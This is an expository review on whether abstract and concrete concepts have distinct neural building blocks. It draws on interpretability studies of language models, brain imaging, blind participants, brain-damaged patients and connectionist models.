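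The context in these experiments is invisible, but the brain also represents visible things in an abstract format. Courellis found that the identity of the pictures was in this format in the ventral temporal cortex, an area that processes what people see, whether or not patients had worked out the rules. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied the geometry of hippocampal activity for places on a screen, using a game in which patients chased virtual prey. This definition of abstraction concerns how a brain arranges information, and it applies to a position or a picture as readily as to a rule, so an abstract format doesn't by itself indicate an abstract concept.

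### Features that language models share across languages

Artificial networks have a counterpart to concept cells. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI described single neurons in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man.

In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to find the active features and the connections between them. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and determined whether the answer was "large" or "grand".

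The team then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, and the model gave a word that meant "small" in the appropriate language, so it was using the shared features. The proportion of features shared between languages was highest in the middle layers, and it was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

One of these shared features represents a visible property and the other a relation between meanings. Both were invariant across languages, so the invariance doesn't distinguish the more concrete feature from the more abstract one.

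### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, varied both the language and the format of the question. They gave two Llama models short lists of example pairs, such as "hot → cold, big → small", followed by a new word to pair in the same way. The prompts were in English, in another language, or in English as multiple-choice questions. They compared two ways of finding where a model represents the relation between the paired words, which is "opposite" in this example.

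The first method tests which of a language model's many attention heads help cause its answer. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers mismatch the examples in a prompt, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", so that the examples no longer indicate the answer "dirty". They then take one head's average output on intact prompts, insert it while the model processes the mismatched prompt, and measure how much more likely "dirty" becomes. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

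The second looks for invariance, using representational similarity analysis. For each head, the researchers measure how similar its outputs are for each pair of prompts. They correlate these similarities with a table that has a 1 for each pair with the same relation, whatever the prompts' formats, and a 0 for every other pair. They then sum the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations to make a concept vector.

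Function vectors varied with question format. For open-ended questions they grouped by relation, even across languages, but for multiple-choice questions they formed a separate group in which different relations had similar vectors. Concept vectors for "opposite" and "category" were largely invariant, with an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

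"Previous" and "next" were not invariant. The best head for these two relations had a correlation of only 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations. The larger model still gave the right answer 98 per cent of the time for familiar lists such as the days of the week, so it didn't need an invariant representation for those. But in a small test with alphabet puzzles, its accuracy fell from 35 per cent with the normal alphabet to 10 per cent after two letters changed places, and to zero after ten or more changes.

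Opiełka and colleagues describe "previous" and "next" as more abstract than "opposite", and suggest that the models fail to generalise because they lack the concepts. A simpler explanation for the low correlation is that the prompts for "opposite" asked for the same relation in different forms, whereas those for "next" arguably asked for different relations that share an English word, such as the day after Monday and the letter beside an asterisk in a row of symbols. The analysis also looked only for linear structure, so it could have missed nonlinear structure such as the circular representation of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found. The study also doesn't compare concrete with abstract concepts, because "opposite" can't be seen or touched either.

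A follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), left out "previous" and "next" and tested seven relations, including "cause" and "plural", in four models. The two kinds of vector came from largely different heads. The top 20 heads for each kind had between zero and four in common, depending on the model.

The researchers also tested both kinds of vector by steering. They gave the model prompts that mixed examples of opposites with translations into French, and added a vector for "opposite" to push it towards an English opposite. For the word "salty", the probability of "sweet" started at 2 per cent. A concept vector raised that probability by 49 percentage points when the vector came from English prompts, 54 when it came from French and 35 when it came from multiple-choice. A function vector from English prompts raised it by 56 points. But one from French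 prompts made the model produce pieces of French words, and one from multiple-choice prompts mainly made it print an opening bracket.

However, concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. In the 2025 study, adding a function vector to such a prompt gave the right answer 58 per cent of the time in the larger model, while adding a concept vector did so only 2 per cent of the time. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors might detect a relation that function vectors then carry out, or that they might belong to a backup mechanism the model seldom needs. Either way, the most invariant representation in a network isn't necessarily the one that contributes most to its answers, so a researcher who looked for primitives by invariance alone could pick out parts that the network hardly uses.

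The Anthropic result, in which shared features did change the answer, does not necessarily conflict with this, because those prompts differed only in language. Function vectors for open-ended questions also grouped by relation across languages, but they stopped doing so when the questions became multiple choice.

### Invariant and concrete

A cell that responds to both Jennifer Aniston's face and her name is about as invariant to surface form as any researchers have found, and the concept of a particular person is concrete. Invariance is therefore not evidence that abstract concepts have their own primitives. Finding less invariance for abstract concepts than for concrete ones wouldn't be evidence either. If a network represented "justice" differently in English and French but "hammer" identically, the reason might be that the words for justice differ more in meaning between the two languages.

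The methods also favour concrete concepts. Researchers usually search for concept cells by showing pictures, which can show a courtroom but can't show justice directly. Nearly all known concept cells respond to people, places, animals or objects, but this is weak evidence that cells for abstract concepts don't exist.

No single-neuron study seems to compare abstract with concrete words directly, although a small or recent one would be easy to miss. Studies at the scale of brain networks do make this comparison. For example, *Frontotemporal network interactions causally support rapid concreteness judgments during reading* combined recordings with electrical stimulation.

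The closest single-neuron study is *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex while 13 people listened to sentences, and sorted the words into nine groups by meaning. The groups included objects, food and animals, but also states such as "happy" and "sad", and relations such as "up" and "behind". Forty-eight neurons responded selectively to some groups. In the main set of recordings, 16 of the 19 selective neurons preferred only one group.

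These responses followed meaning more than sound. Neurons distinguished "sun" from "son" more sharply than they distinguished words that sounded different but meant similar things. Their selectivity also depended on context, falling by almost half in the main recordings when people heard the words in random order.

A neuron that prefers "sad" to "broom" may be responding to emotion rather than abstractness, and a neuron can be just as selective between two concrete words, such as "carrots" and "broom". To test whether concreteness itself makes a difference, researchers would need many abstract words of different kinds, matched with concrete words for frequency and specificity. They could then check whether a decoder trained on one set of words works on another. Some of the data may already exist in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus* (Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues, 2025),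 which reports recordings of hundreds of hippocampal neurons while people listened to speech, since ordinary speech contains many abstract and concrete words.

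## Whether the brain has a second code for concrete words

Single-neuron studies have barely touched the difference between "hammer" and "justice", but psychologists have had a theory of it for decades. Allan Paivio's dual-coding theory holds that concrete words have a whole code that abstract words lack. Montefinese, Visalli and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Fine-Grained Concreteness Effects on Word Processing and Representation Across Three Tasks*. Its premises are:

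- People have two systems for meaning, a verbal system for language and an imagery system for nonverbal content.
- Every word activates the verbal system.
- A word also activates the imagery system if people can perceive what it refers to.

On this view, "hammer" calls up words such as "nail" and also the look and weight of a hammer, while "justice" calls up only words such as "court". Abstract concepts would then have no primitives of their own. Both kinds of concept would use a verbal code, and concrete concepts would also have a second set of primitives.

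### The concreteness effect

Paivio's theory offers an explanation of the concreteness effect, the finding that people perform faster and more accurately with concrete words than with abstract ones. In a lexical decision task, for example, people decide whether a string of letters is a real word, and they usually accept concrete words sooner. They also remember concrete words better, think of associations for them more easily and define them more fully.

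A second code would explain why people remember concrete words better than abstract ones, because either code is enough to remember a word. Suppose each code gives a person a 50 per cent chance of remembering a word, independently of the other. The person then remembers half of the abstract words, which have only one code. Both codes fail for only a quarter of the concrete words, so the person remembers 75 per cent of them.

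The context-availability model, the main rival to Paivio's theory, has only one code. It holds that people understand a word by connecting it to a context, either from the surrounding text or from memory, and that a context comes to mind more easily for "hammer" than for "justice". The gap between concrete and abstract words narrows when experimenters supply a helpful context, which supports this model. But a sentence can also help people form an image, so the result doesn't rule out Paivio's theory.

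The advantage for concrete words is also less robust than it sounds. Abstract words tend to carry more emotion, which can speed up responses to them and hide or even reverse the advantage. Montefinese and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people read 176 Italian words and judged each one's concreteness, pleasantness or grammatical gender. The effect of concreteness on reaction times depended on the task, but from about 450 milliseconds after a word appeared, the pattern of brain activity reflected its concreteness in all three. So the brain registers something related to concreteness even when people are judging something else, but this need not be a second code.

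Dual coding predicts that concrete words should activate areas for perception and imagery more than abstract words do, probably in both hemispheres. Both kinds of word should activate the language areas, which are mostly on the left. Disrupting the imagery system should impair the processing of concrete words but have little effect on abstract ones.

### Where activity differs

Dozens of imaging experiments have compared abstract and concrete words, with conflicting results. Researchers have combined these results in meta-analyses, including Wang, Conder and colleagues' *Neural representation of abstract and concrete concepts* (2010) and Bucur and Papagno's *An ALE meta-analytical review of the neural correlates of abstract and concrete words* (2021). Bucur and Papagno left out experiments with sentences and idioms. They took the points where each experiment reported a difference in activity,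 blurred each point to allow for uncertainty about its position, and looked for places where the blurred points from different experiments overlapped more than expected by chance.

| | 2010 analysis | 2021 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 19 | 32 |
| Participants | 303 | 535 |
| More active for concrete words | posterior cingulate, precuneus, fusiform gyrus, parahippocampal gyrus | the same four, plus the angular gyrus and parts of the middle temporal gyrus, superior occipital gyrus and cerebellum |
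| More active for abstract words | inferior frontal gyrus, middle temporal gyrus | the same two, plus parts of the superior temporal gyrus and inferior parietal lobe |

The fusiform and parahippocampal gyri, on the underside of the brain, help people recognise objects and places. The inferior frontal and middle temporal gyri are important for language. Wang and colleagues therefore concluded that abstract concepts rely more on a verbal system and concrete ones more on a perceptual system, probably through mental imagery.

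That is close to what Paivio would predict, but the agreement between experiments is modest. The largest concrete cluster in the 2021 analysis drew on 11 of 22 experiments, and the largest abstract cluster on 12 of 25. When Bucur and Papagno looked at nouns alone, only three concrete clusters and one abstract cluster remained. All four were on the left, so the noun-only analysis provides no evidence that concrete words recruit both hemispheres.

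Some of the original experiments also called for more mental imagery with concrete words. In two from the 1990s, people formed mental images for the concrete words but only listened to the abstract ones. This can't fully explain the results, since Bucur and Papagno still found four clusters for concrete words after excluding such tasks.

The extra frontal activity for abstract words is harder to explain with dual coding, because concrete words are supposed to use the verbal code as well. Paivio's defenders could reply that people rely more on words when they have no image. Or this area may help people choose among a word's meanings. An imaging study by Penny Pexman and colleagues, quoted in *Neural correlates of understanding concrete versus abstract words* (Bownds, 2007), found a network of association areas active for abstract concepts. Pexman's team thought this contradicted both dual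 coding and context availability, since both theories treat abstract concepts as relatively impoverished.

These comparisons subtract one kind of word from the other, so they can't show what the two have in common. *When abstract becomes concrete, naturalistic encoding of concepts in the brain* (2024) also examined the overlap. Earlier research had linked the areas that responded to both kinds of word more strongly to language than the areas that responded to only one. This fits Paivio's premise that all words share a verbal code, and it counts against the simpler idea that language areas are specific to abstract words.

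### A readable difference need not be an important one

Even a reliable difference between concrete and abstract words may be a small part of how the brain arranges concepts. *The Fluidity of Concept Representations in Human Brain Signals* (Hendrikx and Beinborn, 2020) tested this with existing scans of 16 people who had thought about 180 concepts. Each concept appeared in a sentence, beside a picture or in a cloud of related words. From the 180, the study selected 69 clearly concrete and 63 clearly abstract concepts.

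In three brain areas, including the inferior frontal gyrus and the fusiform gyrus, a decoder distinguished concrete from abstract concepts better than chance for more than three-quarters of the participants. Hendrikx and Beinborn then used an algorithm to sort the same brain patterns into two groups by similarity alone. On average, abstract concepts made up between 45 and 52 per cent of a group, depending on the area and the presentation, which was close to their 48 per cent share of the whole set. If concreteness were the main division, one group would have been mostly abstract and the other mostly concrete.

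A toy example shows how both results can be true. Suppose "hammer" has the activity pattern (9, 1), "cup" (1, 1), "justice" (9, 0) and "theory" (1, 0). The second number is 1 for the concrete words and 0 for the abstract ones, so a decoder would tell them apart perfectly. But the first number varies far more, so grouping the words by overall similarity puts "hammer" with "justice" and "cup" with "theory".

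Hendrikx and Beinborn couldn't identify what the groups had in common. Their scans may also have been too noisy, because models built from text and from photographs predicted the brain patterns hardly better than random numbers. Still, if concrete words had an entire second code, we might expect it to dominate the grouping in at least some of these areas, and it didn't.

### The angular gyrus

The angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain and above the ear, is one of the areas that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones. In *Resolving the Abstract–Concrete Paradox in the Angular Gyrus*, Chiou, Branzi and Jefferies (2026) asked whether it is really more involved in processing concrete meaning. They combined five studies with a total of 127 participants.

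In one study, 24 people received a minute of magnetic pulses to temporarily disrupt the left angular gyrus, and on another day the same pulses to a control site at the top of the head. After each session, they judged whether pairs of words were related in meaning. Disrupting the angular gyrus slowed them by 78 milliseconds for concrete words and 130 for abstract words, but had no significant effect on accuracy. If the area held a code for concrete words only, the slowing should have been greater for concrete words. However, people are slower with abstract words anyway, so part of the extra delay may reflect harder trials. The pulses also reached a neighbouring area.

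Difficulty may also explain the scan results. In a second study, 25 people chose which of three words was closest in meaning to a fourth. The angular gyrus was more active for concrete words, but people also responded to them about 200 milliseconds faster. Before any adjustment, the data were about 546 times more likely if concreteness affected activity than if it had no effect. After Chiou and colleagues adjusted for reaction time, the data were about three times more likely if concreteness had no effect. Adjusting for accuracy had a similar effect, but adjusting for age did not remove the difference.

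Controlling for speed will hide some of the real effect of imagery if images both make people faster and activate the angular gyrus. Comparing concrete and abstract words that are equally hard would be a better test. When another 36 people did the same task and reported their thoughts, they described more visual imagery for concrete words, as Paivio would expect, but also less effort.

Calling the angular gyrus "more active" for concrete words is misleading, because both concrete and abstract words lowered its activity compared with rest. Concrete words lowered it less. People at rest are often remembering and planning, which may keep the area active. But activity rose above the resting level when people judged whether words such as "conscientious" described themselves or Queen Elizabeth II. Those words are hardly concrete, so the area can respond strongly to abstract meaning when a task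 requires it.

### Recording and stimulating the brain directly

*Frontotemporal network interactions causally support rapid concreteness judgments during reading* used electrodes inside the skull, which give a more precise picture than a scanner. Nineteen epilepsy patients read single words and decided whether each referred to something they could directly perceive. Brain responses to concrete and abstract words began to differ about 250 milliseconds after a word appeared, on the underside of the temporal lobe, and the difference reached the frontal lobe from about 400 milliseconds. Most of the areas that differed were more active for concrete words. Part of the middle temporal gyrus was more active for abstract words, but only with a looser statistical threshold.

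The inferior frontal gyrus was also more active for concrete words, the reverse of what both meta-analyses found. A likely reason is that patients answered "yes" if a word was concrete, so every concrete word was also a target, and the frontal activity may partly reflect recognising a target or preparing to say yes. The earliest differences came well before the patients responded at around 950 milliseconds, but a person can recognise a target long before pressing a button. Having half the patients answer "yes" to abstract words would separate the effect of concreteness from the effect of being a target.

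The researchers also stimulated the brains of five patients during the task, using only words that the patients had previously classified correctly. Stimulating any of four sites on the underside of the temporal lobe made the patients less accurate, with no significant difference between concrete and abstract words. So these sites don't behave like a store used only for concrete words. Stimulating three frontal sites harmed judgements of concrete words more than judgements of abstract ones, but a greater tendency to answer "no" could also explain this. Stimulating any of these temporal or frontal sites also disrupted reading aloud or silently in clinical tests, so the patients may have had trouble reading the words rather than understanding them.

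Words from the middle of the concreteness scale, such as "profit", produced intermediate activity, and in most areas this activity didn't depend on the patient's answer. The researchers therefore suggest that concrete words produce a stronger and more consistent signal, which is a simpler explanation than two codes. People learn concrete words earlier and agree more about what they mean. A decoder trained on clear cases also placed the intermediate words near the middle of the scale, but this is weak support because a decoder that had learned almost nothing would tend to do the same.

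### Rainbows and colours without sight

"Cup" and "freedom" differ in many ways at once, including whether people can perceive the referent, whether it is an object, and when they learned the word. Studying people born blind can separate some of these differences. Blind and sighted people can both perceive rain, but a rainbow has no sound, smell or feel. It is an object in the world that people born blind can know about only through language and inference.

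In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) scanned 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people as they listened to Chinese words. They compared "rainbow" with "rain", "island" with "beach", and colours with shapes. The first item in each pair is imperceptible to people born blind. The imperceptible and perceptible words did not differ significantly in rated concreteness, familiarity or emotion. The study also included abstract words such as "freedom" and names of everyday objects such as "cup".

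The differences appeared in the anterior temporal lobe, the front part of the temporal lobe:

| Part of the left anterior temporal lobe | Main result |
|---|---|
| Upper | more active for "rainbow" than "rain", but only in blind people |
| Side | more active for "freedom" than "rainbow" in blind people |
| Inner | more active for "cup" than "freedom" in both groups, and for "rain" than "rainbow" in blind people |

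So for a blind person "rainbow" resembles "freedom" in one part of the brain but not in another. The contrast between abstract and concrete words therefore involves at least two distinctions, whether people can perceive a thing and whether the word refers to an object. The result for the upper part held up in a second experiment with the same participants, but the result for the inner part was only a non-significant trend.

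*Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* reports that some areas support knowledge of object colours only in sighted people, while the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe supports it in both blind and sighted people. Bi (2021) therefore proposes, in *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain*, that the brain has one code derived from the senses and another derived from language. A sighted person would have both codes for the colour of a banana, and a blind person only the one from language.

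This is the best evidence for something like Paivio's theory, and it has some further support. The eLife summary of *Early language exposure affects neural mechanisms of semantic representations* (Wang, Wang and Bi, 2023) reports that the same upper area was less sensitive to word meaning in people who had less exposure to language early in life. We would expect this if the area's knowledge comes from language.

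Blind people might instead connect colours to their other senses. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites John Locke's account of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. But in one experiment, activity in blind people's language-related brain areas reflected how similar colours are, while in sighted people activity in the visual cortex did. This favours language over private comparisons with sounds as the source of blind people's colour knowledge.

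However, blindness removes only one of the senses that imagery draws on. Urbaniak, Paczyńska and colleagues (2025), in *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals*, studied an area of the visual cortex that responds to motion. In 20 people born blind, a decoder using activity in this area could tell spoken concrete nouns from concrete verbs with 55.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It failed with abstract nouns and verbs. The area may represent the physical difference between the things and movements that concrete words refer to. The effect was small, and the researchers couldn't show clearly that it was specific to blind people.

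Lacking a sensory code also seems to do little harm to meaning. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf or Blind* (2025) reports that blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically. If sensory primitives were essential to these concepts, we would expect blind people's judgements to be quite different. But similarity judgements may be too crude to reveal what is missing, since two people can agree that red is close to orange even if only one of them has seen these colours.

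### One hub instead of two stores

The two codes may not be separate stores. In *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 33 stroke patients looked at grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judged whether each is normally red. Most of their brain damage was outside the visual cortex. Yet the more damage a patient had to the nerve fibres between the visual cortex and the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe, the less well activity in the visual cortex reflected the items' usual colours. These patients also did worse on tests of colour knowledge.

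If the visual cortex held colour knowledge independently, losing the link to language areas should have left that knowledge intact. Liu and colleagues checked that damage to the early visual pathway didn't explain the result. But their evidence is a correlation across patients, and the link might help people retrieve colour knowledge rather than store it.

The hub-and-spoke account includes this kind of connection. The spokes are areas specialised for one kind of information, such as sight, sound, movement or language. A hub, originally placed in the anterior temporal lobe, combines information from them into a concept. Both "hammer" and "justice" use the hub, but "hammer" draws more on the spokes for sight and touch. Later versions add other hubs or treat the anterior temporal lobe as graded, with each part most sensitive to the spokes it is most strongly connected to.

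A graded hub would explain the results from blind people without separate stores for concrete and abstract concepts. Striem-Amit and colleagues found that the inner part of the anterior temporal lobe was more strongly connected to areas that process objects, and the upper part to language areas. *In search of different categories of abstract concepts* reports a similar arrangement. Brain activity often falls when a word is similar to the one before it. In this study, it fell on the underside of the left anterior temporal lobe after pairs of living things or artefacts, and on its side after pairs of emotions or attitudes.

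These results don't prove that the hub is graded, because scanners blur the boundaries between neighbouring areas, and three areas with different jobs would look much the same. The accounts differ more clearly on the effects of brain damage. Losing a shared hub should harm both kinds of concept to some extent, whereas losing an imagery store should mostly spare abstract ones. Some patients lose mainly concrete words, which could result from losing a separate imagery store or from damage to the part of a graded hub nearest the visual areas.

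### Why location is weak evidence for primitives

"Hammer" and "justice" could activate different brain areas because each area has more of certain features, even if both words have some of every feature. Similarly, a library can keep cookery and law books on different floors, though all the books use the same 26 letters. Subtracting the brain activity for one word from the activity for the other would remove the part they share.

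The opposite mistake is also possible, because a scan can't pick out single cells. Two words could activate the same area equally while using entirely different cells within it. Location matters even less in an artificial network, where swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

We also can't tell what information a concept contains from the usual function of the brain area that responds to it. One common explanation for the brain's specialised response to living things is that people know animals mainly by sight. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 people born blind with 22 sighted people and found a distinctive response to words for birds and mammals in both groups. In the blind group, at least, this response can't come from memories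 of what animals look like.

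## The same features in different number or overlap

The best-known argument that abstract and concrete concepts are built from different parts comes from brain damage, which usually harms abstract words more but in a few patients harms mainly concrete ones. One of these patients could define "supplication" but did not know what a poster was. Neuropsychologists call this pair of opposite losses a double dissociation, and many take it as a sign that the two abilities depend on separate systems. But a shared system could also produce both losses. A small artificial network from 1991 had a single store of features for all its words, and damaging different connections could make it lose mainly abstract or mainly concrete words.

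### Patients who lose one kind of word

The more common loss is easiest to see in deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. Most readers can pronounce a written word either by turning its letters into sounds or by recognising the word, grasping its meaning and then saying it. People with deep dyslexia have lost the first method, so they can't read invented words aloud and have to read real ones through their meaning. This leads to mistakes such as reading "cheer" as "laugh", "sword" as "words" and "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony" (Plaut and Shallice, 1991, *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*).

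These patients read concrete words much better than abstract ones, so they may be able to read "face" but not "faith". Shallice and Cooper (2013), in *Is there a semantic system for abstract words?*, compare the first four patients studied in detail. Even the patient with the smallest gap, GR, read 50 per cent of concrete words but only 10 per cent of abstract ones.

The trouble with abstract words may lie in choosing which word to say rather than in their meanings. Another patient, LW, understood written words but could read aloud only 48 per cent of highly concrete words and 8 per cent of abstract ones. The researchers who studied LW suggested that a word such as "idea" activates many related words, which makes it hard to choose the right one. Healthy people showed a similar difference when they had to name words from definitions, finding 77 per cent of concrete words such as "barrel" but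 only 23 per cent of abstract words such as "betray".

The opposite loss is called the "reversed concreteness effect". Patient SBY, who had a viral infection of the brain, could define 94 per cent of abstract words but only 50 per cent of concrete ones. Patient AB had what doctors would now call semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meaning. He defined "pact" as "friendly agreement" but said he had forgotten what "hay" meant. Reviews disagree about his scores. Shallice and Cooper report that he defined 85 per cent of abstract words and 24 per cent of concrete ones, while Hoffman gives 90 and 50 per cent.

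Gvion and Friedmann (2013), in *A selective deficit in imageable concepts*, describe Nissim, a 64-year-old man who had a stroke in the back left of his brain. He could discuss the social risks of unemployment in detail but couldn't say what he had eaten for breakfast. Given definitions, he came up with 80 per cent of the abstract words, including "inheritance" and "elections", but only 48 per cent of the words for things that are easy to picture, such as "carrot". The test may exaggerate the gap, because most definitions of the easily pictured words contained another such word, and he had trouble understanding those too. But he also named none of 15 pictures and only one of seven objects by touch, although he made the right gesture for all seven.

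| Patient | Task | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| KF | reading aloud | 73% | 14% |
| GR | reading aloud | 50% | 10% |
| CAV | reading aloud | 36% | 55% |
| SBY | defining words | 50% | 94% |
| Nissim | naming from definitions | 48% | 80% |

Difficulty would be enough to explain why some patients lose abstract words more than concrete ones, since any damage is likely to affect harder words first. Shallice and Cooper argue that difficulty is a much weaker explanation for patients who lose concrete words more than abstract ones, because there is no obvious mental process that abstract words would make easier.

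Several researchers think these patients have lost visual knowledge, which matters more for concrete words than for abstract ones. One patient, SC, could talk fluently about his anxiety but couldn't name the tool he used to clear snow. He was much better at confirming that a knife is used for cutting than that it has a blade. Nissim could name the biblical Abraham's son, whom he had never seen, but not his own son. If this explanation is right, the reversed effect is evidence that abstract and concrete concepts have different ingredients, or at least the same ingredients in different amounts.

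### Groups of patients

Researchers studied most of these patients because their symptoms were unusual. Some may have known abstract words unusually well before they became ill. If so, we could learn little from their scores about how most brains work. Studies that select patients by diagnosis avoid this problem, but their results conflict.

Hoffman reports on 19 people with semantic dementia who took part in one laboratory's research between 2003 and 2012. They judged which words were closest in meaning. All 19 did better with concrete words than with abstract ones, by 9 to 44 per cent. But two studies elsewhere, of 12 and 11 patients, found that people with the same disease did better with abstract words.

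To find out why, Hoffman and a colleague gave the tests from all these studies to the same seven patients. The patients did much better with concrete words on the test from Hoffman's laboratory and equally well with both kinds on the other two. The abstract words in the Hoffman test were much harder to picture than those in the other tests, and its concrete words were easier. The choice of words therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement.

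Shallice and Cooper object that the study of seven patients had no healthy comparison group. Healthy people also do worse with abstract words, so equal scores on abstract and concrete words could mean that the disease had harmed patients' understanding of concrete words more, closing the usual gap. They put more weight on a study by Loiselle and colleagues, which compared seven people after surgeons had removed the front part of one temporal lobe with 15 people who had lost the hippocampus and amygdala on one side and 15 healthy people. All judged whether words were synonyms.

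Loiselle and colleagues reported the results as z-scores, the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the healthy average. The seven patients scored −1.06 for abstract words and −3.53 for concrete ones, so they were much further below normal with concrete words. The 15 patients who had the other operation scored almost the same on both, with −2.24 for abstract words and −2.23 for concrete ones.

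A z-score can make a small loss look large when healthy people's scores vary little. Suppose the number of mistakes healthy people make has a standard deviation of one for concrete words and three for abstract words. A patient who makes four more mistakes than average with each kind then scores −4 for concrete words and −1.3 for abstract ones. But this effect can't easily explain why only one of the two patient groups had such uneven scores. The result is good evidence that the front of the temporal lobe matters more for concrete words than for abstract ones, although it comes from only seven people.

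### A network that can lose either kind of word

Plaut and Shallice wanted to know whether a single system could produce the symptoms of deep dyslexia. They built a network that read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. The words came in pairs of one concrete and one abstract word that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact" or "rope" and "role".

They described each meaning with a subset of 98 features. Concrete words averaged 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7. This choice drew on research by the psychologist G. V. Jones, who found that how easily people can make factual statements about a word correlates with its imageability at .88. Ease is only an indirect measure of how many features a concept has, because people may know a lot about justice that they find hard to put into words.

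The network read a word in three steps:

1. The letters activated a small group of intermediate units, which then activated the features of the word's meaning. This direct pathway gave a first, rough version of the meaning.
2. The active features sent signals to ten "clean-up" units, which sent corrections back. Over several rounds, the pattern of features moved towards the nearest meaning the network had learned, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of the nearest valley.
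3. A second part of the network converted the corrected meaning into speech sounds.

The clean-up step lets words that look alike have very different meanings. "Cat" and "cot" can start with similar patterns of features, as long as each pattern begins in the right valley. Damage can shift the boundary between the valleys so that "cat" ends up as "cot".

After training, the network read all 40 words correctly. Plaut and Shallice then randomly removed a proportion of the connections between two groups of units and tested it again. They repeated this 50 times for each location and each level of damage.

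| Damage | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct pathway | better with concrete words |
| Clean-up pathway, slight or moderate | little difference |
| Clean-up pathway, severe | better with abstract words |

Plaut and Shallice explain the first result by saying that concrete words have more features. Suppose "tart" has 18 features and "tact" has five, and damage to the direct pathway lets through only a third of each word's features. "Tart" still has six, which may be enough for the clean-up units to restore the others. "Tact" has only one or two, and several other words may share them.

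The last result surprised them. They explain that concrete words depend heavily on the clean-up units, whereas the direct pathway can often handle an abstract word without them. The toy example suggests one reason. If the clean-up units stop working and the direct pathway gets each feature right 95 per cent of the time, it gets all five features of "tact" right 77 per cent of the time, but all 18 features of "tart" only 40 per cent of the time. The real network didn't need every feature to be right, but a meaning with more features still gives the direct pathway more chances to make an error.

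The network also reproduced some of the patients' mistakes. It misread abstract words as similar-looking words more often than it misread concrete words this way, and it was more likely to read "tact" as "tart" than the reverse. Similarly, in 73 per cent of patient KF's visual errors, the word he said was more concrete than the word on the page. CAV tended to make the opposite mistake, and so did the network after severe damage to the clean-up pathway.

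### What the network implies about the patients

Plaut and Shallice asked whether they had simply built in the difference between abstract and concrete words, and answered "yes, but not simply". They had chosen the number of features, but they hadn't designed the network to lose concrete words, and it read both kinds equally well before it was damaged. They removed connections at random, so the damage didn't target particular features.

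A double dissociation therefore doesn't prove that two kinds of concept have different primitives. It can also arise when both kinds use the same system but depend on its pathways to different degrees. In this network, a difference in the number of features was enough to cause the dissociation.

However, concrete and abstract words didn't have quite the same features. Plaut and Shallice took 67 features from an earlier network for concrete words, including "living" and "found in woods". They had to add 31 more, such as "has duration", to tell the abstract words apart. Concrete words had these extra features only occasionally. The explanation of the double dissociation depends on the number of features rather than their kind, but a stricter test would describe both kinds of word with one set of features.

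Tim Shallice, who helped build the network, later argued for separate systems. He and Cooper reply that the network loses mainly concrete words only under "a rather specific set of assumptions", and that the reversed cases are therefore better evidence for a separate system. They think abstract words need an additional system, probably in the left inferior frontal gyrus, that can represent how several things relate.

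They point out that brain damage in patients with the reversed effect generally spared this area. They also cite an experiment in which magnetic pulses to the area made people less accurate at recognising abstract words but not concrete ones. But the pulses may instead have disrupted the mental control people need to choose among an abstract word's meanings.

Another reason to doubt that the network explains the reversed cases is that it only read words aloud, whereas SBY and AB had to define them. Averaged over all the damage, it read 55 per cent of concrete words and 49 per cent of abstract ones, a much smaller gap than most patients have. The network also fits semantic dementia poorly. Semantic dementia damages meaning itself, so its closest equivalent in the network is probably damage to the clean-up pathway, which never produced a clear advantage for concrete words. Yet all 19 patients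 in Hoffman's group had that advantage. The comparison is loose, since the patients judged synonyms rather than reading aloud, but it suggests that the number of features isn't the whole explanation.

### Concepts without a common core

Two concepts can also have the same number of features but differ in how their examples share them. All hammers have a handle and a heavy head. A parliamentary debate, a polling booth and a show of hands are all examples of democracy, but it is hard to find a visible feature they have in common. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called this pattern family resemblance. Some games need other players, some depend on chance and some require physical skill, but no feature seems to belong to every game.

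Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller (2021), in *Modelling concrete and abstract concepts using brain-constrained deep neural networks*, tested what this difference would do in a network with twelve areas, modelled on parts of the brain for sight, hand movement, hearing and speech. The connections between areas followed known nerve pathways, and each area had 625 excitatory neurons, the kind that activate others. The network learned without being given the right answers, through Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together and can weaken when only one is active.

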